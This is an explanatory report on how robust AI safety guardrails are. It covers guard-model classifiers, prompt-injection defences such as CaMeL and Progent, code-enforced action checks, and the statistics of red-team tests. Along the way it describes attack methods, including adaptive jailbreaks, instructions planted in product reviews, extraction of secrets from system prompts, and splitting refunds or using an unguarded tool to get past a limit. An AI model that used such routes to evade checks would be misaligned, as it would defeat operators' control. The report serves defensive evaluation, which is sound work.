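Most operators can't use Anthropic's classifiers on another company's model, but they can download a guard model, a ready-made safety classifier, from developers such as Meta, Google, IBM or Alibaba. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts, most from public collections and 145 new.

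Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy was 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones. No model scored above 51.0% on the new prompts. The models whose accuracy fell least already had low scores on the public prompts. For example, IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B went from 56.2% to 49.7%.

| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
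| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% |

The new set has only 145 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points, and they were written for the study to be difficult. The public prompts included about 500 harmless ones, while 135 of the new prompts called for a refusal, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 93% on the new set. This difference raises permissive models' scores on the public prompts, but it can't explain Qwen3Guard-8B's drop, because that model caught 82.0% of the harmful prompts overall.

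Young suspects that some models had seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that the study cannot prove it. The new prompts were also less explicit about their aims, so a classifier that had learned to recognise alarming vocabulary would miss them even if it had never seen the public prompts. Under either explanation, a score on a public benchmark is weak evidence of how a classifier will handle new attacks. The same problem affects newer products such as the open input classifier in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which is built from a constitution and has results on seven prompt-safety benchmarks, all public.

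Two of the ten models sometimes answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of returning a verdict. Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%, and some of those answers contained the harmful material that the models were supposed to block. Young attributes this to the models' origin as general-purpose assistants. An operator can contain the problem by having the wrapper accept only a fixed set of verdicts and treat any other output as a block.

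Guard models can also make mistakes without an attack when the text they check includes documents the assistant has looked up. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) added harmless Wikipedia passages to 6,795 harmful requests and counted how often five guard models changed their verdicts. On average, the models changed their verdict on the request in 10.9% of cases and on the response in 8.4%. The rate for requests ranged from 3% to 24% across models.

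About 72% of the flips on requests went from right to wrong. The researchers checked a sample of 150 flips on responses by hand, and 64% of those went the same way. One document was enough to cause most of the effect, and for some models random passages did as much damage as relevant ones. When She and colleagues repeated the test with harmless requests, most of the flips on requests went from wrong to right. Encyclopedic text seems to make the models more likely to judge any request safe.

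Two obvious remedies helped little. Giving one model more time to reason reduced flips by about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 on responses. Telling the guard models to ignore the documents reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five input classifiers, a larger share of the remaining flips went the wrong way. The shop could avoid the problem by checking the customer's message before adding any documents, but it would then need to check the documents separately to catch instructions that a stranger had planted in a product review.

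### Why the results differ so much

The gap is partly due to what the researchers counted. Young tested a guard model on its own and scored each prompt separately. Anthropic tested a whole system, including the main model's trained refusals, and recorded a serious failure only when one method worked on most of the questions. Young's 33.8% and Anthropic's one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts are therefore not directly comparable.

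But narrow classifiers and general guard models also differ, first in how much they cover. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to all CBRN weapons instead of only chemical weapons, the false refusal rate was about 1.74%, well above the 0.38-point rise for the narrower version. General guard models have to cover everything from fraud to self-harm, where the same words may be harmful in one setting and useful in another. A narrow classifier can also be set to block readily, because few honest users ask about its subject. The shop's refund rule is narrow, but no general guard model would enforce it, since a request for $240 is not harmful content. The shop would have to write its own rules and examples.

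Developers also concentrate their effort on a few dangers. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that a jailbreak for biological misuse took 5 hours, while one for other harmful content took 10 minutes. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted (R² = 0.097), and Davies credits the gains to engineering effort. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that experts needed much longer to jailbreak models for some kinds of request, but it found vulnerabilities in every system. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that the amount an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably differed more than a hundredfold across four leading models. These comparisons cover all of a model's safeguards, so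 they can't show how much of the difference is due to classifiers.

Secrecy helps the defender as well. Anyone can run a downloadable guard model privately and try thousands of messages before sending one to the real system. Every attempt on a closed classifier passes through the provider, which can suspend an account that keeps triggering it. Sharma and colleagues told their testers how the system was arranged but left some details out of the paper for security. Secrecy also makes the provider's claims harder for outsiders to check. Young excluded commercial classifiers because their terms of service restrict adversarial testing, so their performance on the same 145 prompts is unknown.

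Finally, providers retrain their classifiers when they learn of a new attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this for Claude Fable 5, with a classifier that blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases. A guard model that an operator has already downloaded does not receive such updates automatically.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that automates most of this retraining for a guardrail sold by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Once staff confirm that something has slipped through, language models write about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless. The system keeps every example that the current classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, and only some of the easy ones. It then retrains from the original base model on everything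 retained so far, which prevents the classifier from forgetting earlier lessons. The new version is ready for release if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any old one. The score is F₁, which combines P, the share of blocked items that were really harmful, with R, the share of harmful items blocked:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R), here multiplied by 100.

A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor examples.

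The classifier needs continued updates because retraining fixed each known problem, and kept it fixed, but did little to prepare the classifier for some later ones. For example, the original classifier had not learned to block requests for help with gambling, and its F₁ on them was 52.4. That rose to 60.0 after three updates aimed at other threats, and to 98.6 after the update aimed at gambling.

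Speed therefore depends on noticing failures, and the 16 hours do not include the time an attack goes undetected. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer Anthropic has added to help with this, in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse just after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, this flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, with 1% false positives. The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for misuse that both miss, but the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. A 1% false positive rate is tolerable for choosing what to investigate, but using the assessment to block conversations would refuse about 20 times as much traffic as the production classifiers do. Because the assessment comes after the response, it can help improve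 the next version of a classifier but can't prevent the user from reading that response.

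## Do rules enforced in program code hold better?

Rules in program code hold better against persuasion, provided that a programmer can state the rule exactly and that every route to the forbidden result passes through the check. A customer may convince a shop's AI assistant that a manager has approved a $240 refund. When the assistant calls the refund function, the function checks the staff records for an approval, finds none and holds the payment. Further stories from the customer don't change the amount or the record that the function reads. To get the money, the customer has to deceive the employee who approves refunds or find a gap in the rule.

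### What the refund check leaves open

The shop's original function lets three $90 refunds on one order through, a gap that counting totals closes:

```
function refund(order, amount):
    if already_refunded(order) + amount > 100 and not staff_approved(order, amount):
        hold for approval
    else:
        pay(order.customer, amount)
```

After a first refund of $90, a second would bring the total to $180, so the function holds it. The shop still has to decide whether to total refunds by order or by customer. A limit per order would let a customer with three orders get $90 back on each, and a limit per customer fails if one person opens several accounts. The function also has to finish recording one payment before it considers the next, or it could check two simultaneous requests against a total of zero and approve both. These are ordinary programming problems that a programmer can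 test for without involving the model.

Other rules can't be checked with a simple comparison. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that opened machines can't be returned, when the shop accepts them for 30 days. No money moves, and the reply contains no sum or account number for a program to check. Code can block a particular phrase, but the same false advice can be worded in many other ways. The shop could have code insert the returns policy word for word, but it would still need a classifier or a person to judge the rest of the assistant's reply.

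### A filter with no recorded leaks

Code can reliably check text for an exact string. Deep, Emmons and colleagues, from the testing company Swept AI and the University of Michigan, tested this in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). They put three secrets, including an access token, in a model's system prompt and tried nine defence configurations. An attacking model sent 10 messages per round for up to 500 rounds, building each time on the most successful messages from the round before. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters turned off.

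A reply scored 0.30 for each secret it contained, 0.10 for the assistant's name and 0.05 for each run of seven or more words copied from the prompt. The researchers treated a score of 0.9, the total for all three secrets, as a critical leak.

| Defence | Round of first critical leak |
|---|---|
| Screening of the user's message | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | 84 |
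| Stated ranking of system over user instructions | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |
| All defences combined | None in 500 |

For the defences that failed, scores stayed near zero for many rounds, then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round. The exact order may be partly due to chance, since the paper describes repeat runs only for the two configurations that held.

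Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Four of the five failed defences were of this kind. The other screened users' messages with fixed patterns and a separate classifier, and it failed first, so putting a rule in code is not enough by itself. Message screening has to catch a request that an attacker can phrase in endless ways, whereas the output filter only had to look for text its programmers already had.

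The filter's perfect record is weaker evidence than it appears. The filter blocks replies that contain text copied from the prompt, and the scorer records a leak only if a reply contains copied text. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both rely on exact matching, so a reply that reworded or encoded a secret would pass the filter and be counted as safe. The design therefore nearly guarantees a score of zero, and that score doesn't show how often such leaks occurred.

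The researchers also tested all the defences together without the filter. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10. One exact secret is worth 0.30, so no attack obtained a secret word for word. The other defences together kept the secrets from appearing in plain form, and the filter would have stopped the leaks here, which were fragments of the prompt's wording.

The paper reports that the filter allowed zero leaks in 15,000 attacks across six runs of 5,000, but six such runs make 30,000. The smaller figure would fit the three runs of one configuration. Every attack was a single message, and the researchers did not count how many legitimate replies the filter blocked. For example, if the shop's system prompt included the returns policy, the filter might stop the assistant from quoting it. Swept AI also sells the kind of testing that the paper recommends.

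None of these problems affects the paper's advice to keep secrets out of prompts. With only the providers' default safety settings on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all three secrets within 10 rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so within 300. If a function on the shop's server holds the password and the model can only call that function, the model's input contains no password to leak.

### Code checks against written instructions

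Two other 2026 studies compare a written policy with a system that adds checks around the model. The system with added checks did better in both, although the two setups differed in more than code.

*An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) studies models that summarise roadside messages and advise traffic operators. The guarded system has five layers: fixed text filters, a small safety classifier, a strict output format with limits on permitted actions, a store of verified documents, and a panel of judges that votes on each proposed action.

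In tests run before the system was tuned, each attack was a single message containing malicious instructions. Unprotected models accepted all of these messages, and models with a safety prompt accepted 96%. A simpler guard, which checked the output's format and blocked forbidden actions, lowered the rate to 60%, and an early version of the guarded system lowered it to 57%. Most of the improvement at this stage came with simple code checks, but even the guarded system accepted more than half of the attacks, too many for any operator to use it.

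After tuning and with all five layers active, the guarded system accepted none of 500 attacks spread over two turns, compared with 22.6% for the safety prompt. It wrongly blocked 2.7% of harmless inputs. The checks took no more than 118 milliseconds in 95% of cases, which is fast enough for advice to operators but not for braking or steering.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because Dewangan and Msahli give conflicting baselines. In one passage they put the unprotected models' failure rate in the two-turn test at 0.6%, but in another they imply a rate above 34% for one of the same models. If 0.6% is correct, the unprotected models failed three times and the guarded system never failed, while the safety prompt made the models far worse. Even with zero failures in 500 trials, the guarded system's true failure rate could be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The messages were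 simulated, and no attacker studied the guarded system and tried again. The classifier and some of the judges are learned models too, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of code.

The financial study, *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026), tested whether a model applies a written policy properly under ordinary conditions, with no attacker. It ran Llama 3.1 70B on 300 invented banking cases per condition at Santander's AI laboratory. For each case, the model had to choose one of five decisions, such as approving, declining or deferring, and give its reasons.

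In one version, the model applied the policy in its system prompt. The other version added code that decided clear-cut cases. For example, it escalated any transaction above $1 million with a risk score over 0.7. This version also had the model choose from three pre-generated candidate decisions, and rejected reasons that were too short or repetitive.

Accuracy rose from 42% to 91%, and the Matthews correlation coefficient (1 for perfect agreement with the correct decisions, about 0 for guessing) rose from 0.43 to 0.88. The share of deferrals that gave a human reviewer nothing useful to act on fell from 27% to 7.4%.

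The accuracy figures favour code because the researchers set the correct decisions using rules based on the same risk scores, regulatory flags and measures of missing information as the code. But the code decided only 32.7% of cases, so it can account for at most 32.7 of the 49 percentage points by which accuracy rose, and the other changes must account for the rest.

The drop in empty deferrals is less convincing. The researchers automatically gave a perfect score to every deferral that code wrote. About 41% of the deferrals that the model still wrote in the same system were empty. The overall difference was not statistically significant under normal conditions (p = 0.162), partly because the model with only a written policy deferred so few cases. The code that checked the model's reasons could measure their length and variety of wording, but a model can meet both requirements without telling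 the reviewer anything useful.

Well-formed explanations can also hide bad decisions. When de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González removed information from the case files, the correlation with correct decisions fell to 0.285 in the version with added code. Only 8.8% of that version's deferrals counted as empty, so a bank that checked only the explanations would have noticed little wrong.

### Restricting what untrusted text can do

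A limit on refund amounts doesn't stop a prompt injection that stays under the limit. If a stranger plants text in a product review that leads the assistant to refund $90 on the stranger's own order, the function allows it because the amount is within the limit. CaMeL and Progent address this by limiting the actions that outside text can cause.

In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, a planning model sees the user's request but none of the outside material. It writes a short program that fixes the possible steps in advance. If a customer asks what other buyers think of a coffee machine, the program might be:

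```
reviews = get_reviews("coffee machine")
summary = reader_model("Summarise these reviews", reviews)
reply(customer, summary)
```

The reader model has no tools. Planted text can distort its summary, but the program contains no line that pays a refund, and the reader model can't add one. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the software running the program also records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, the software checks those records against a policy. It could, for instance, refuse to send one customer's address to another.

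The protection applies to one agent at a time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that it can fail when one protected agent passes outside text to another as an instruction.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and places a check between it and its tools. A list of rules specifies which tools the agent may call and with what values, and code blocks all other calls. A language model writes the list from the user's request, so the rules for a question about reviews would allow reading reviews but not paying refunds.

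The model can propose new rules as the work proceeds. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules allow and A(P′) the set under the proposed rules, the software accepts the change automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new rules allow nothing that the old ones forbade. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or from a setting that the operator has chosen.

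Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the rules. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though every expansion of what the rules allowed was approved automatically. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

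Both designs assume an honest user. That makes sense for a personal assistant, but the shop's user is the customer, who may be the attacker. If the customer asks for an undeserved refund, paying it becomes part of the task, and a plan or rule based on the request would allow it. Progent lets operators add fixed rules that no request can override, and the $100 limit should be one of them. But each rule checks one call at a time, so three $90 refunds would still pass. When Progent blocks a call, its default message to the agent includes the reason and a request to try other tools or arguments, which could lead a helpful model to split the payment.

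### What these designs cost

Restrictions that stop attacks also stop legitimate work. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compared both designs and a third of its own on 15 open models, most of them small.

| Design | Honest tasks completed | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.4% | 16.7% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 4.9% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.14% | 93,700 |
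| CapLite | 28.1% | 0% | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but completed fewer than half as many legitimate tasks as the unprotected agent. Small models often failed to write a program that would run, and one failed in 68% of attempts.

CaMeL reduces task success less for stronger models. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues on the management of industrial equipment, it lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent can't add a step when it discovers that it needs one, because it can only follow paths already in its program.

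Some tasks require what these designs forbid. For example, an agent can't follow the instructions in a supplier's email if text from an email may never determine its actions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that 34 of 41 defences couldn't handle tasks that depend on such text. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced a benchmark with more tasks of this kind. Nearly all the defences that had done almost perfectly on older benchmarks struggled on it.

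*ActGuard* (2026) reports that, with one 2026 model on that benchmark, CaMeL let no attack succeed but also completed no tasks under attack. A model that refuses everything would get the same result, so the attack figure means little unless it is read alongside the task figure. CaMeL might have failed partly because it wasn't fully set up for the benchmark. *AutoDojo* (2026) left it out of its own tests on the same benchmark because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tools.

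Progent reduces usefulness less, but its protection depends on the quality of its rules, which a model usually writes. In tests by Xu and colleagues, attacks against Progent succeeded 3.0% of the time with the smallest Qwen3 model and 14.2% with the largest. Larger models were more likely to carry out planted instructions, and the rules they wrote did not offset this. Code enforced the rules exactly, but some of the rules allowed attacks.

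CapLite uses ordinary code instead of the model for this job. The code works out the rules from the tools' descriptions, and permits a payment or message only if the user's request states details such as the recipient and the amount. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded. Much of the loss in usefulness came from small models that left necessary steps out of their plans. CapLite doesn't restrict the wording of messages, so planted text could still make a message to the right person misleading.

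The attacks in these comparisons did not adapt to each defence's responses, so a persistent attacker might succeed against Progent more often than these attacks did.

### Every effect has to pass through the check

A well-written check is useless if the system can produce the same result by another route. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) builds a general argument on this. Let E be the set of effects a system can produce, such as payments, messages and database changes, and let G be the set its rules cover. Effects in E but outside G are unprotected. Rules for effects outside E do nothing, though they may make the system look safer. McCann's criterion for a sound design is E = G.

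One of McCann's examples is an agent with tools for email, databases and web browsing. A filter checks outgoing email for sensitive information, but no rule covers the browser, which can also send information out. An agent could similarly get around the shop's refund check by issuing store credit.

McCann argues that adding more filters can't reliably close such gaps, citing Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. The theorem shows that no procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as never breaking the refund policy, unless all programs have the property or none do.

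McCann proposes checking requests for action instead of predicting what programs will do. The model and its code can compute anything, but to produce an effect they must submit a structured request, such as "refund, order 512, $240", to a single gate that either carries it out or refuses. Comparing $240 with a $100 limit is simple, whatever produced the request. McCann reports 454 computer-checked theorems, which prove, among other things, that every effect a program can express in a formal model of such a system goes through the gate. An operator would still have to show that its own software matches the formal model and has no other route to an effect, such as a forgotten database password.

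The theorem supports the argument less than the point about coverage does, because an operator can check the email a program is about to send without predicting everything the program might do. Filters still have trouble with that email because, as McCann also says, nobody can write an exact definition of "harmful" or "misleading" for all possible text.

McCann also calculates that if a monitor covers 99% of the ways a system can act, the chance that at least one of 100 independent actions escapes it is about 63%. Real actions aren't independent, since an honest assistant may never use a tool the monitor misses, while an attacker who finds that tool can use it every time. The share of routes covered is therefore a poor guide to risk, and one open route to the shop's money could matter more than all the closed ones.

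Complete coverage doesn't make the policy right. McCann, who works for the company Mashin, writes that a system with a bad policy "faithfully executes the bad policy". If the shop's programmer types 1,000 instead of 100, the gate will let a $900 refund through without malfunctioning. The argument concerns actions, and McCann still recommends training and content filters for what a model says. Most existing agent frameworks let code act directly, so McCann expects that operators will have to redesign their systems rather than add a gate afterwards.

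A shop with only a few tools can get much of the benefit more cheaply by putting the limit in one payment service that handles refunds, store credit and discount codes, and giving the assistant no other access to money. A program can also check the assistant's replies before they are sent, but if the assistant misstates the returns policy in its own words, the program has nothing it can compare with the policy.

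## What makes a test of circumvention informative?

Suppose the shop collects 500 messages that have tricked other companies' assistants and sends them all to its own. None produces an unapproved refund, so the shop knows those 500 messages don't work. But a customer who wants the money will read the assistant's reply, change their story and try again, and the shop hasn't tested what happens then.

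### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

A static test uses attacks chosen before the test, often from a public collection. In an adaptive test, a person or program adjusts the attacks in response to how the defence behaves.

Attacks usually get onto a public list because they worked on an earlier model. Developers have since had time to train against them, and may even have tuned the new defence on the same list. This may be one reason the best guard model in Young's tests fell from 91.0% accuracy on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones. Even if nobody trained on the list, its compilers had never seen the new defence, so it contains no attacks designed for that defence's weaknesses.

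In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had reported near-zero attack success. The researchers also criticise developers' common practice of testing a defence with a standard automated attack that uses little computing power and isn't adapted to the defence. The 90% figure is for skilled attackers with plenty of computing power, so it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary customer would succeed.

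Newer models show a similar gap between adaptive attacks and fixed disguises. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), the models stopped nearly all the fixed disguises, and most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive.

Fixed lists are still useful for checking that old problems haven't come back. OpenAI replayed known jailbreaks against GPT-6 Astra for this reason, and also ran new rounds of automated attacks. A failure on a fixed list is clear evidence of a weakness, but a good score is harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the set came largely from jailbreaks that had already worked on the older model, that model was bound to do badly on it, and part of the improvement would reflect how OpenAI chose the tests.

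### A protocol for testing checks on actions

According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), the 12 beaten defences all worked inside or alongside the model, by training it, instructing it or trying to detect malicious text. Defences such as CaMeL and Progent, which use code to restrict an agent's actions, had mostly been tested only on fixed benchmarks. Progent's developers had tried some adaptive attacks, but nobody had independently tested the whole group in the same way. Narisetty and colleagues wrote a protocol for doing so.

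The protocol covers any defence of this kind that outsiders can run, starting with Progent and CaMeL. Testers use two benchmarks, ASB and AgentDojo, which has 97 simulated tasks and 629 security cases. The attacker controls at least one source of text that the agent reads, knows the system's design and exact policy, and can revise each attempt. The attacker may also try to deceive the people who approve actions, but can't alter the model's weights or the code that enforces the policy.

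Testers then measure how often an attack leads to the forbidden action, how much legitimate work the agent completes compared with an undefended agent, how often the system asks a person for approval, and how much the checks cost to run. Approval requests matter because a person who gets too many may stop reading them, and an attacker can also try to mislead that person.

If attack success stays near zero against a strong attack optimised for the defence, that would support the view that checks on actions improve on defences that rely on a model. If it climbs as it did for the 12, the earlier low figures measured only resistance to a known list of attacks. But the protocol doesn't set a minimum budget for a "strong" attack, so any low result could mean that the testers didn't try hard enough.

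That problem affects the first run. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's rules. They took the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo applications, paired each task with every planted goal for that application, and repeated the whole study three times. Their adaptive attack targeted the model that writes the rules because the rest of Progent's checking is ordinary code.

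| Application | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped, but the adaptive attack succeeded less often on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the changes meant to mislead the rule-writing model also made the planted text less persuasive to the agent. A real attacker could use the standard attack wherever it worked better. Choosing the better attack for each application gives an average success rate of 4.8%, which is a fairer figure for an adaptive opponent than the 2.6% average for the adaptive attack alone.

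No attack worked in the workspace application even without a defence, so the results there can't show whether Progent stops attacks. In the case the researchers traced, the agent read the planted instruction, ignored it and answered the user's question. Excluding workspace, the average attack success rates are about 39% with no defence, 6% with Progent under the standard attack and 4% with Progent under the adaptive one.

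Progent also made the agent less useful. The share of tasks completed under the standard attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a model.

The adaptive figures are close to the 0.5% to 4.2% that Progent's developers found in their adaptive tests with GPT-4o. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company LaunchSafe builds tools of this type, say their result is consistent with code-enforced checks being harder to attack but doesn't establish it. They didn't test attacks that use only actions the rules allow, such as getting a $90 refund under the shop's $100 limit. They plan to study these attacks next.

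### What a test report has to state

An attack success rate is an estimate for a particular kind of attacker, with particular aims, under particular conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that testers should write these down as a threat model before comparing rates. Otherwise, two rates can differ because the testers measured different things.

The report should first state what access the attacker had. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see a model's weights and internal activity, those who can see its scores for possible outputs, and those who can see only its final output. The shop's customers are in the last group. But if the shop used a model that anyone can download, an attacker could study a private copy with full access and then send the shop only the messages that had worked on it.

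An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their access to the model. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the system's design, so that its safety doesn't depend on a secret an employee could leak. A test in which the attacker knew nothing about the shop's rules could overstate how well they would hold against a former employee. The report also has to state the testers' limits on attempts, hours, money or computing power, and whether they saw the result of each attempt before making the next.

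Differences in how successes are counted can reverse a conclusion. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper by Huang and colleagues that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses to each request with their own attack and picked the most promising, but they took only one response for the rival. If a request has a 1% chance of success each time, 392 tries will produce at least one success about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, and at least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. Another study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak on that model, although the two studies used different judges.

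An attack success rate is only meaningful if the test's requests are ones a model should refuse. In one published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, ten concerned political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues checked these ten against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly violate it in only one case, would be borderline in seven, and would be clearly acceptable in two. A model that answered all ten would still have a 100% attack success rate in that category.

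The term "universal jailbreak" has several definitions. Anthropic's testers had to get answers to all eight target questions, while *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* counts any method that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area as universal. A method that got answers to seven of the eight questions would be universal under the second definition but not Anthropic's.

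Someone or something also has to judge each result. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is

r = tα + f(1 − α)

Suppose attacks on the shop succeed 0.5% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but mislabels 1% of failures as successes. The reported rate would be about 1.4%, nearly three times the true one, and roughly two-thirds of the reported successes would be failures.

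A judge can also make one system look safer than another even when it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the reported attack success rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Using several judges reduces the influence of any one. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used the same five judges for every model and required four to agree, though judges that share a blind spot can still agree on a wrong answer.

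For refunds, the shop can tell whether an attack worked more reliably from its payment records than from a panel of models. A judge that read only the chat might count the attack as a success because the assistant promised $240, even though the refund function had held the payment.

Finally, the report needs the false refusal rate on normal traffic, measured on the same version of the system with the same settings. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers a larger "safety margin" than those of earlier models, so they block more harmless requests to miss fewer dangerous ones. If the attack success rate falls after such a change, the classifiers may simply be blocking more requests, without being any better at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones. Figures from different versions, like those often quoted together for Anthropic's first classifiers, can't show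 whether that ability improved.

### Zero failures and repeated attempts

A test with no successful attacks doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can work out how large p could be before a clean result became unlikely, which by convention means a chance below 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

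p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If every attempt to circumvent a control fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the success rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The bound is 1% for 300 failed attempts and 0.02%, or one success in every 5,000 attempts, for the 15,000 attacks that Deep and colleagues say their output filter withstood.

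The same formula applies to honest traffic. If the shop sends 300 ordinary messages through a classifier and none are blocked, the false refusal rate could still be as high as 1%. At 10,000 ordinary messages a month, that would be 100 messages wrongly blocked.

Whether a small rate is acceptable depends on how often people can try. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

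With a 0.5% success rate, one attempt will almost certainly fail, but 500 attempts have about a 92% chance of at least one success. An attacker with a script could make that many in an afternoon unless the shop limits how many attempts a user can make.

Together, these two formulas give the required size of a test. After 600 clean attempts, the upper bound on the success rate per attempt is 0.5%, so the shop still couldn't rule out a 92% chance that a customer with 500 attempts would beat the system. To keep that customer's chance below 5%, the success rate per attempt would have to be about 0.01%, and showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 29,000 clean attempts. Limiting how often one customer can try may be easier than running that many tests.

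These calculations assume independent attempts, but real attempts often aren't independent. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for Claude Opus 4.5 against adaptive prompt injection in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attacks would succeed about 38% of the time with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

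One likely reason for the gap is that some targets are much easier than others. Suppose the shop tests 100 situations, and attacks always work in five of them and never in the rest. The success rate is 5% on the first attempt and still 5% after 100. If each attempt instead had an independent 5% chance of working in every situation, 100 attempts would produce at least one success in over 99% of situations. The average success rate on the first attempt is 5% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. Testers should therefore report results for each situation and for several numbers of attempts.

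An attacker who learns creates the opposite error. In the experiment by Deep and colleagues, where the attacking model built on its earlier successes, one defence had its first critical leak in round 247. Each round had ten messages, so a tester who stopped after round 246 would have seen 2,460 attempts without a critical leak and calculated an upper bound of 0.12% on the rate of such leaks. That bound wouldn't apply to later attempts, because an attacker who has found a message that works can send it again.

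Counting people can be better than counting messages. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, cites Anthropic's later result of no universal jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts (CNAS, 2026). Treating these attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.0015% on the success rate per attempt. That is far too precise, because one person's thousands of messages may all explore the same few ideas.

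About 183 people actively participated in Anthropic's earlier contest, and none found a universal jailbreak. If each person counts as one trial, the upper bound on the success rate is 1.6%, so as many as one in 60 similar people might succeed under the same conditions. In the public demonstration that followed, four of 339 participants (1.2%) got answers to all the questions. The demonstration used a different version of the classifiers, so its result doesn't confirm the bound, but it shows how no successes among nearly 200 people can be compatible with several in a larger group.

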